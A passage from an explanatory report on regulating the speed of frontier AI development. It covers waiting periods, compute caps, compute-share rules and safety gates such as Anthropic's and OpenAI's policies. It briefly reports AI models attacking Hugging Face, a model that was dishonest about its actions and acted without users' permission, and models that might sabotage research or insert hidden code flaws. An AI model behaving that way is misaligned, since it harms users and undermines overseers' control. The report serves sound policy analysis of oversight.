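| 2 times | 127 days | 165 days | 250 days |
| 5 times | 131 days | 192 days | 336 days |

The nine-month wait has a disproportionate effect because it is longer than the original cycle, so researchers may have to use a model two generations behind the newest.

AI Futures Project's simulations also show the effect growing as AI becomes more useful. Compared with the group's limits on computing power, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Slower progress at high levels is attractive if people use the added time well, but it also means the world spends more time with the most dangerous models. That is probably why such a rule did so badly in Gan's scenario when safety research achieved nothing.

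A wait can also cause no delay because the company has other work to do. Suppose the 120-day cycle consists of a 90-day pretraining run and 30 days of later training. If researchers have already designed the pretraining run with an older model, they can start it the day the newest model is finished. The wait then ends just as the later training begins, and the cycle still takes 120 days. The newest model did not help design that run, but it can help design the one after.

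A wait makes the most difference if each model takes less time to build than the last. Say the next five models would take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days. Without a wait, the company would have all five after about 233 days. With a 90-day wait before each, it would need up to 683 days, and with a 14-day wait up to 303. (The true figures would be lower if older models did useful work in the meantime.)

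Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). A control rod absorbs neutrons, which makes each round of the chain reaction smaller and keeps it from running away. A waiting period separates the rounds of self-improvement but does not limit how much better each model may be than the last. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a related objection by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's proposals.

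Yoon is right about a wait of fixed length, so the agency's power to lengthen the wait is an important part of the proposal. It brings the proposal closer to the adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. But the agency would need grounds for lengthening the wait, and the obvious grounds are the measurements that a waiting period was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What people can do with the time

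A waiting period can be useful even if it doesn't slow development, because testers can examine a model before it influences its successor. If they find on day 40 that the model inserts hidden flaws into code, the company doesn't have to search its successor for damage. AI Futures Project values the rule partly because it delays the point at which a model could sabotage AI research.

The group also expects that, under its rule, the public would usually get a model before the company could use it for research, which would give society more time to respond. Only a long wait would reliably ensure that order. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. If the model finished training in early February, a 90-day wait would have ended in early May, before the public release, while a nine-month wait would have lasted until November.

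During a wait, testers can give the model artificial research tasks, but they can't see how it behaves as a real researcher among hundreds of colleagues until the wait is over. It would therefore make sense to follow the wait with a period of limited, closely monitored research, instead of allowing unlimited use on day 91.

### What counts as a new model

Developers often keep training a model after they start using it. According to Freedom Bunker, for example, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18. If every update restarted the waiting period for the whole model family, Google's researchers might never get to use Gemini 4. But if updates never restarted it, a company could finish an early version, wait 90 days, and then improve it as much as it liked.

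Lawmakers could avoid both problems by applying the waiting period separately to each saved copy of a model's weights. Researchers could use any copy that was at least 90 days old. A company that updated its model every day would always have a copy available for research, but the newest one would be 90 days old.

Amodei's version is harder to apply because it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a law would have to define the baseline for that comparison. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 5 points higher on the invented index than the one before it. A company could then make four updates of 4 points each and gain 16 points without waiting. It would be better to compare each model with the best one that had already completed a wait. The second update would then have to wait, because it would be 8 points above that model.

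The effect of a waiting period also depends on whether a new model is compared with the company's own models or with the best in the industry. Under an industry-wide comparison, a company in second place could immediately use a model that matched the leader's, while the leader had to wait. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who accuses Amodei of wanting lawmakers to hold competitors back until Anthropic catches up. An industry-wide comparison could have a similar effect for whichever companies were behind, but a rule that made every company wait whenever it improved substantially on its own models would not.

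### What counts as helping research

Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and presumably not all of that code makes models more capable. A new model might help build its successor by fixing a bug in the program that schedules training runs, grading another model's answers during training, or writing exercises for the next model to practice on. A researcher might also ask the new model to explain a paper, and an auditor would have trouble telling whether the answer helped build the successor.

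AI Futures Project wants auditors to look at what a model did and decide whether it amounted to conducting or assisting AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some practice. A company could make the auditors' job easier by blocking the model from whole teams and code repositories until the waiting period ended. This would also stop some harmless work, but auditors can check what a model had access to much more easily than what its work was for.

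A company could also get around a waiting period through its customers. If it releases a model after 30 days, an outside firm could use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. AI Futures Project noticed this problem with its limits on computing power, and proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. A waiting period needs a similar rule. It should also prevent rival developers from using the model in their own research as ordinary customers. Otherwise, they could start using it for research before the company that built it.

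### Where safety work ends

The exemption for safety work is the hardest part of the rule to define. According to Mathur, Anthropic is trying to make its models better aligned by improving its pretraining data and the environments in which the models practice tasks. If this work qualifies for the exemption, a new model could help with it as soon as Anthropic cleared the model for internal use. But better data and better practice tasks are also among the main ways to make the next model more capable.

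AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind. One of its solutions is to exempt only safety research that the company publishes, including the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be giving the results to its competitors. But researchers may avoid using the company's best methods in work they have to publish, which would make the work less relevant to the models that matter. Removing the exemption would be even simpler, but it would deprive safety researchers of the best available assistant during the period meant for their work.

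Anthropic currently decides for itself where safety work ends. Tech Trenches points out that the essay says an evaluator could make this judgment, but doesn't say that anyone outside the company checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. Amodei seems aware of the general problem. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wrote in September that companies might find it easier to get around limits on using AI to improve AI than assessments of how models behave.

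### Anthropic's delayed training run

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January at the earliest, instead of November. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and work on its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay applied to pretraining, though some news reports, including Johnson's, describe it as a six-week delay in releasing a model. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models and restricted the internal use of one.

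The 14-day hold keeps a finished model out of research, whereas the six-week postponement delays the start of a training run but leaves Anthropic free to use its existing models to plan that run. If those models find a better training method during the six weeks, the next model will arrive later but may be more capable than it would have been.

Outsiders can't verify the length of the delay. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that November, so the delay had not yet affected what customers could buy.

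### Too short or too long?

Häggström finds the 14-day hold so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day holds would then gain 84 days, while six 90-day holds would gain 540 days, about a year and a half. Häggström generously assumes that no progress happens during a hold. If the previous model can do half as much research as the new one, the six 14-day holds gain only 42 days.

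According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei answers that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That is true, but the two-week hold starts when training ends, and Anthropic has to clear a model before staff can use it for anything. If clearance took ten days, the hold would add only four days. Two weeks is also little time for outsiders to learn much, since METR took eleven weeks to study the company's rate of progress. The hold is more useful as a trial of the definitions above, if Anthropic publishes what it learns about applying them.

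Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Amodei's reason is probably the size of Anthropic's lead. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies from each other, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. A legal requirement would address the gap between the leading US companies by binding all of them, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

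A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of a six-to-12-month lead, and the company would have to wait again with every new model. In the illustration, if each model made research twice as fast as its predecessor did, the wait would set the company back 45 days per generation. A foreign rival that kept up its own pace would eliminate a six-month lead in four generations. If each model made research only 1.2 times as fast, that would take 12 generations. The wait therefore sets the company back most when each model speeds up research most, which is also when the wait is most useful.

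Supporters reply that the rival would slow down too. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and stronger protection for model weights and research secrets. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and leaves room for reasonable precautions.

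These replies support a temporary wait better than a permanent one. AI Futures Project itself expects pacing in the United States alone to gain at most a year or so, and wants the country to speed up again if China is about to take the lead. Amodei mentions an agency's power to lengthen the wait. Lawmakers concerned about China taking the lead would probably want the agency to have the power to shorten it too.

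## Limits on computing power

Regulators can count computing power, but they have to infer capability from tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. An operation (often written FLOP) is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

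Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the run takes about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An auditor can estimate this total from the number of chips and the dates of the run, without testing the model or finding out which older models helped to build it.

Developers can also calculate how much computation a training run will use before they start it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, considers this the main advantage of limiting computation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that people learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain.

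The drawback of limiting computing power is that the number of operations used predicts a model's capability only roughly. A small training run with better data or methods can produce a more capable model than a large run. Researchers also know much less about the effect of computing power used after pretraining than about the effect of pretraining itself.

### Caps on a single training run

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that countries ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, developed the idea further. Its draft agreement has the United States and China lead a coalition that limits both the size of training runs and dangerous research.

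| Operations | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers need advance approval, and an international body may monitor or pause the run |
| More than 10^23 after pretraining | Forbidden |
| More than 10^24 in total | Forbidden |

People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap, and train them further within the limit of 10^23 operations. A run of 10^24 operations costs about a million dollars. It is a quarter the size of the run behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in early 2025, and about 1/500 the size of the largest runs at the time of the proposal.

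MIRI doesn't think that today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense. It puts the cap far below them because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. That is a good argument for a low cap, but it would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as 10^24. Keep the Future Human, an online essay, uses 10^27 in its example of a similar ban. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a nonprofit's advice to the US government, would require a license above 10^25 instead of a ban. (Existing rules with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations only identify models that need extra scrutiny.)

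A cap also needs a definition of a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only pretraining, because that is more practical and fits the known relationship between computing and performance. But if Hammond is right that the newest capabilities come mostly from later training, this would leave out the main source of those capabilities. MIRI's separate limit on later training addresses the problem, provided that regulators add up all the later training a model receives. Otherwise, a developer could put the same model through ten rounds of later training, each using just under 10^23 operations, without breaking the rules.

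### Limits on training speed

A cap on the total leaves developers free to reach it as quickly as they like. A limit on how many operations a data center may perform per second would instead guarantee some warning time:

warning time = operations needed to reach a dangerous level ÷ operations per second

Suppose regulators think that a training run of 10^27 operations could be dangerous and want a year's warning. They would have to limit training to about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, the top speed of roughly 32,000 H100s. The limit would have to cover all the machines working on one model, since ten data centers training it together, each running at the limit, could finish the run in five weeks.

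Some proposals have a similar effect on small data centers because they regulate any data center above a certain speed. ControlAI would require a license for data centers faster than 10^17 operations per second, the speed of about 100 H100 chips. An unlicensed data center would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, the amount at which ControlAI would require a training license. Licensed data centers would have to track their hardware and identify their customers, but the license wouldn't limit their speed.

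MIRI's draft covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Each H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A cluster of 16 would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. MIRI thinks someone might notice such an unusually long run, but doubts that anybody could reliably monitor clusters this small.

The run would take 730 days only if the chips always worked at top speed. At half speed, it would take four years. A developer could finish sooner by waiting for better training methods before starting. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer who waited 262 days could complete the training in another 332, for a total of 594 days.

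Regulators might eventually build such limits into the chips. Keep the Future Human describes chips that connect only to other approved chips, and chips that stop after a licensed amount of work and need new permission to continue. It also suggests capping how fast a finished model may run, for example at 10^20 operations per second. This cap would restrict how much research a company's AI systems could do at once, so it could slow recursive self-improvement even without limits on training.

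### How efficiency gains erode a cap

A fixed cap gets weaker every year because developers learn to do more with the same computing. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years

effective computation = cap × g^t

If training algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a training run at the cap on computing power will achieve as much after two years as a run nine times as large would have achieved at the start. MIRI uses this estimate of 3 times a year, from a 2024 study, but adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. Other published estimates are about 6 times a year and 16 to 60 times a year.

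| Efficiency gain per year | Effective size of a fixed cap after two years | How often the cap must halve to stay equally strict | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 run, two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | Every 7.6 months | 81 days |
| 6 times | 36 times | Every 4.6 months | 20 days |
| 16 times | 256 times | Every 3 months | 3 days |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | Every 2 months | 5 hours |

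An agency could probably keep up with the lowest estimate by revising the cap twice a year. To keep up with the highest, it would need a schedule that lowered the cap automatically, and the schedule would have to assume some rate. If the law assumed a rate of 3x a year and the true rate was 6x, the effective cap would be four times its intended size after two years. If the rates were reversed, it would be a quarter of its intended size.

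The relevant estimate depends partly on the cap's purpose. Matching an existing model can get cheaper faster than surpassing the best one, because followers can learn from the leader's work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, points out that companies a few months behind can train on a leading model's outputs and buy the same datasets later for much less. A cap meant to keep a known dangerous ability from spreading would therefore have to fall faster than one meant to stop anyone from passing today's frontier.

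A strict cap would probably lower these rates too. Some improvements help mainly in large runs, and researchers need computing power to find them. Researchers at MIT estimated that replacing an older type of neural network with modern transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations but by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. A developer who can't do large runs benefits less from such an improvement and may never discover it.

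Even with these efficiency gains, a cap on computing power slows development. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* reports that the computing used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective computation grows nearly 14-fold a year. Once developers reach the cap, it grows only 3-fold. If each doubling of effective computation adds about the same amount of capability, progress continues at about 42% of its rate before the cap. If efficiency instead grew 60-fold a year, progress would continue at 73% of its rate before the cap.

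A fixed cap is therefore a poor way to stop development for long. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the effect of each operation would grow 3.5 billion times over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. To stay equally strict, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^15, which one H100 can perform in three seconds. A reply to *A Narrow Path* calls this the plan's main weakness, since regulating large data centers doesn't easily prevent better algorithms.

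MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. In monitored runs, developers could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If the restriction worked, the cap could stay where it was. But regulators would have to police what researchers discover and share, which is much harder than counting chips. MIRI also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then a run of 10^24 operations could already achieve what would have taken 3 to 9 × 10^24 when MIRI wrote its proposal.

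### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project would regulate how a company divides its computing power, without limiting the total. Its August 2026 proposal begins with a pause during which companies may use their chips only to run existing models for outside customers, and must leave any other chips idle. Auditors would need little interpretation to apply this rule, because any training would break it. The AI Futures Project would prefer to let safety research continue too, but thinks this would make the rule too complicated for a pause introduced in a hurry.

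Training could resume once the government had set the minimum shares of a company's chips that must go to outside customers and to published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have to use at least 70,000 for outside customers and at least 25,000 for the research, though it could donate some of those 25,000 to safety nonprofits instead. It could use the remaining 5,000 as it liked.

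The safety share would start at around 5%. AI Futures Project considers this low enough that little harm would follow if companies secretly spent all of it on making models more capable. With 70% for customers, 25% would initially remain for ordinary AI development, falling to 5% as the safety share rises to 25%. The rule would therefore slow companies only gradually, although the government could raise the customer share in the meantime.

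The government would track the capabilities of unreleased models, perhaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index with some secret tests added, and raise or lower the minimum shares accordingly. This has the same measurement problems described earlier, but errors would do less damage. A misleading score would make the shares slightly too strict or too lenient until the next adjustment, whereas under a speed limit it could put a company in breach of the law.

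Cutting a company's development computing by 90% would slow development by much less than 90%. Suppose the company used half of its chips for development and must reduce this to 5% of them. In the rough formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.45, so a tenfold cut leaves 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of the old speed. AI Futures Project assumes that the company's safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as using another 5% of its computing for development would. That raises the result to 48% of the old speed.

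ChinaTalk uses similar reasoning to argue that American companies could give up much of their computing without losing their lead. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so a large cut would set them back only a few steps. American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing as Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. On the same scale, a tenfold cut would shorten that lead by about 11 months, nearly eliminating it if China's supply of chips and copied methods were unaffected. But slower American companies would also give Chinese developers less to copy.

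### Why the safety research has to be public

As with the safety exemption from a waiting period, auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, and the company knows far more about its own projects than the auditors do. AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with this share of their computing power, so auditors would only have to check that the companies had published it.

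Suppose one of three equally strong companies uses the chips it has set aside for safety research to find a way to train models 10% more cheaply. Keeping the method secret would give it a 10% advantage, but if it has to publish, it pays for all of the research and its rivals get the same 10%. It would do better to use those chips for safety research, which might at least reduce its own risks and improve its reputation. Outsiders reading the published work could also spot blatant cheating.

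The incentive is weaker if a company cares about more than its position relative to its rivals. A cheaper training method saves the company money even when its rivals also have the method, and the company with the most chips may benefit most. The rule would also spread accidental advances to every competitor, including those in China. AI Futures Project accepts this for safety research but is more reluctant to have American companies publish all their AI research unless other countries do the same.

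AI Futures Project would allow some secrecy so that safety researchers don't avoid their company's best methods for fear of revealing them. By default, companies would publish all their results. They would also publish all their code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see everything and make sure that any progress on capabilities became public.

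AI Futures Project is unsure about the details and offers an alternative to publication that it considers competitive. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would adjust the required share accordingly. This protects trade secrets but requires the difficult judgment that publication was meant to avoid. Neither version guarantees good research, since a company can meet a quota with dull experiments.

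### Most of the added time comes early

AI Futures Project's main criticism of its own proposal is that constant shares add most of their extra time while AI capabilities are still relatively low. Suppose AI development passes through four stages, each taking half as long as the last because AI does more of the research, and minimum shares make every stage take three times as long. Just over half of the added time then falls in the first stage.

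| Stage | Without the rule | With the rule | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 months |

Over half of the added 45 months come in the first stage and only 7% in the last. AI Futures Project would prefer the reverse, unless companies can't stop competitors from stealing or copying their models. In that case, spending longer at low levels may be better because there is less to steal. Early months were also better in Gan's scenario, because early safety research makes all later steps safer.

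The government could raise the shares over time, but the increase would have to be large. To add 12 months to the last stage instead of 3, the rule would have to make that stage take nine times as long as it would without the rule. By the same rough formula, the share for development would then have to fall to about 0.4%. The formula may not hold at such extremes, but the result suggests that the limit would be hard to audit, because an error of one percentage point of a company's computing power would be more than twice the amount allowed for development.

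A growing company could also expand its development without breaking the limit. If it tripled its number of chips every year, 5% of its computing after two years would equal 45% of what it had at the start, which is almost as much as the company in the earlier example used for development before the rule. Efficiency gains would let it do even more with that computing. A limit on the number of operations used for development would prevent this growth in computing, but a company could then no longer increase its research by serving more customers.

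### How companies could get around the rules

AI Futures Project expects companies to prepare for a pause by generating training data beforehand, then using it once training resumes. If generating data would normally take half the computing needed for the next model, a company with a full stockpile could build that model in half the time once it was back to 5%. A pause introduced without notice would limit such stockpiling, but Congress rarely gives companies so little warning.

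During the pause, people could also keep finding ways to run models with less computing power. The company would need fewer chips to serve the same customers, but it would have to leave the spare ones idle until the pause ended. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off, because it could use up political support and the lead over rivals while computing power accumulated. It adds that a simple slowdown is still probably better than nothing.

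As with a waiting period, a company could get help from its customers. In later training, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts takes the same kind of computing as answering customers. An outside firm could therefore buy the attempts, grade them and sell the best ones back as training data. If such firms used a seventh of the computing reserved for customers, the computing for development would triple, from 5% to 15% of the total.

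AI Futures Project proposes an agreement not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, which would rule this out. Auditors with access similar to that of privileged employees would check whether the customers were genuine and where training data came from. AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were sufficiently harsh.

Even an honest company might struggle to meet the customer share. Suppose its customers use only 40% of its chips. For customers to account for 70% of the computing it uses, it would have to leave 43% of its chips idle, and it could use less than 3% for development. It would probably cut its prices to attract more customers, which would be good for the public. But a new company with talented researchers and no product would have nothing to sell, so a fair version of the rule would exempt companies well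 behind the frontier.

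## Permission to proceed only after safety has been shown

Two companies that wait the same number of days, or set aside the same share of their chips, may differ greatly in how carefully they work. Regulators could account for this difference with a safety gate, a rule that lets a company take the next step in development only once it has shown that the step is safe enough, whether this takes a week or ten years. A gate has five parts.

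1. A trigger, such as a model passing 150 on the invented index, or a plan to start a large training run.
2. Required evidence, which may be a few test results or a complete safety case.
3. An assessor, who examines the evidence and may run further tests.
4. A decision by somebody with the power to refuse.
5. Consequences of failure. The company might have to add safeguards and apply again, or withdraw a model it already uses.

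Under a gate, the rate of progress depends on how long a company takes to build each model and show that it may continue, rather than on a fixed limit. Suppose each model is 10 points better than the last and takes four months to build, and the company needs two more months to show that it may continue. Progress is then 20 points a year. If AI cut each step to half a month, the same gate would allow 120 points a year. The gate would therefore do little for people who worry mainly that society can't adapt in time, unless "safe enough" also covered society's defenses.

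Lawmakers who cap the speed of development limit C in the earlier inequality, C ≤ G, and hope that G keeps up. With a gate, someone checks whether the inequality holds before each step.

### From the 2023 policies to the dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Other developers wrote similar policies. The elements they share, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the company can put safeguards in place, and an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without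 full testing, a company could meet its own conditions for proceeding because it had tested carelessly.

A company can also change the safety conditions it set for itself. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without meeting requirements it had promised earlier. The dispute concerned a commitment about ASL-4 that Anthropic had changed in the meantime. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a document linked from its website. The company therefore hadn't hidden the change, but outsiders could do nothing about it except complain.

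In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others continued to train and deploy models, the less careful developers would be left at the frontier. thezvi calls this argument an excuse in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This is a real problem for a promise that only one company keeps, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

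thezvi's most important criticism is that the revised policy has no gate before deployment, so the company can simply release a model. He also objects that Anthropic no longer commits to keeping the practical ability to pause, and worries that it therefore won't seriously consider pausing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the remaining commitments that seem to matter most are regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives, the board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance in capabilities.

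The revised policy also changed what Anthropic has to show. The company now promises to explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks, and aims to have credible outsiders review the explanation. A model with inadequate safeguards can pass this test if its benefits are large enough. A company will seldom conclude that it should stop if it counts its own place at the frontier as a benefit. The August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

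### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI moved in the other direction after its models attacked Hugging Face. Altman argued in September that the older policies focused on releasing finished models and paid less attention to what happens during development, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully. (Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error part of later training.) Requiring a safety case at this point is better than requiring it at release, because a model can do harm during training.

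OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further and called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues such a run. OpenAI considers full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The documentation it wants to require today may therefore fall well short of a safety case.

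IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a review of the safety case by several senior managers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This rule is especially useful because it stops a busy or reluctant manager from keeping the run going by doing nothing.

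The company would also record where it had used each model's output, for example to generate training data or to grade other models. If a model turned out to be misaligned, the company could undo its effects on later models.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the evidence changes as a model develops. During training, when the company is less sure of the model's alignment, it relies more on isolating and monitoring it. A board committee oversees the process, but everyone who can refuse permission is part of OpenAI or the foundation behind it.

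OpenAI has refused permission at least once, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems said that the model wasn't always honest about its actions and went ahead without asking users for permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

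This is decent evidence that the gate works, but Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI could skip a version without serious harm to its business. A harder test would be a model that customers badly want and that fails only on risks they can't see.

### Power to block a model

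In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed giving the government a similar power. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the safety of American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test large models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed that a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

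Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review the unredacted version.

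The interval between reports may be too long. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so by the time of the next report a developer could have finished several models since the last one. Anthropic acknowledges that faster progress may require more frequent reports.

For the decision itself, the framework gives lawmakers a range of options. In one of them, an agency could act on any of four findings:

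- the company hasn't published the required documents,
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest,
- the evaluator didn't have enough time or access, or
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk and require it to go to court for each penalty. With both restrictions, a company could proceed without permission unless somebody had found a violation and persuaded a judge. If the evaluator found no significant risk, the agency could not act, even if its own experts disagreed.

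Critics saw a similar problem in a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the bill seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block development or deployment.

Amodei's November principles would introduce checks earlier in development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a well-defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal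 safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their model weights.

The fifth principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would have the government block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". It is the principle most closely related to speed, but it doesn't specify a rate of development.

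thezvi supports these requirements but doubts that they would bind anyone who wanted to evade them. In thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself already has one document for California's AI safety law and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for real. The major companies test their models anyway, so a legal duty to test adds little unless somebody acts on bad results.

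A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI made nearly the same proposal. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, as in Pachocki's common limit. They also want evolving limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

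The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence also sets conditions for proceeding, since it calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

| | Trigger | Who decides | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal rules | A frontier reinforcement-learning run, internal use, release | OpenAI's managers | The run doesn't start, or the model stays where it is |
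| Anthropic's June framework | Large developers with large models | An evaluator, then an agency or court | Fines, or a ban on deploying further models |
| Amodei's November principles | Training, internal use, release | The government | The government blocks the step |
| The 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | The ban continues |

The 2025 statement is the only one that requires public consent. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be controllable, the public might not want one. But the statement doesn't define how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support, so in practice the ban would last until a government chose to lift it. Supporters can reasonably answer that this is how democracies settle most questions. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have gone further and proposed a bill that, Common Dreams reports,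 would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

OpenAI's position on full recursive self-improvement is similar to the statement's. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports the company's view that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", and that proceeding must also depend on informed democratic choices. The practical disagreement is over how much development may continue in the meantime and who gets to declare it safe.

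### A ceiling on risk

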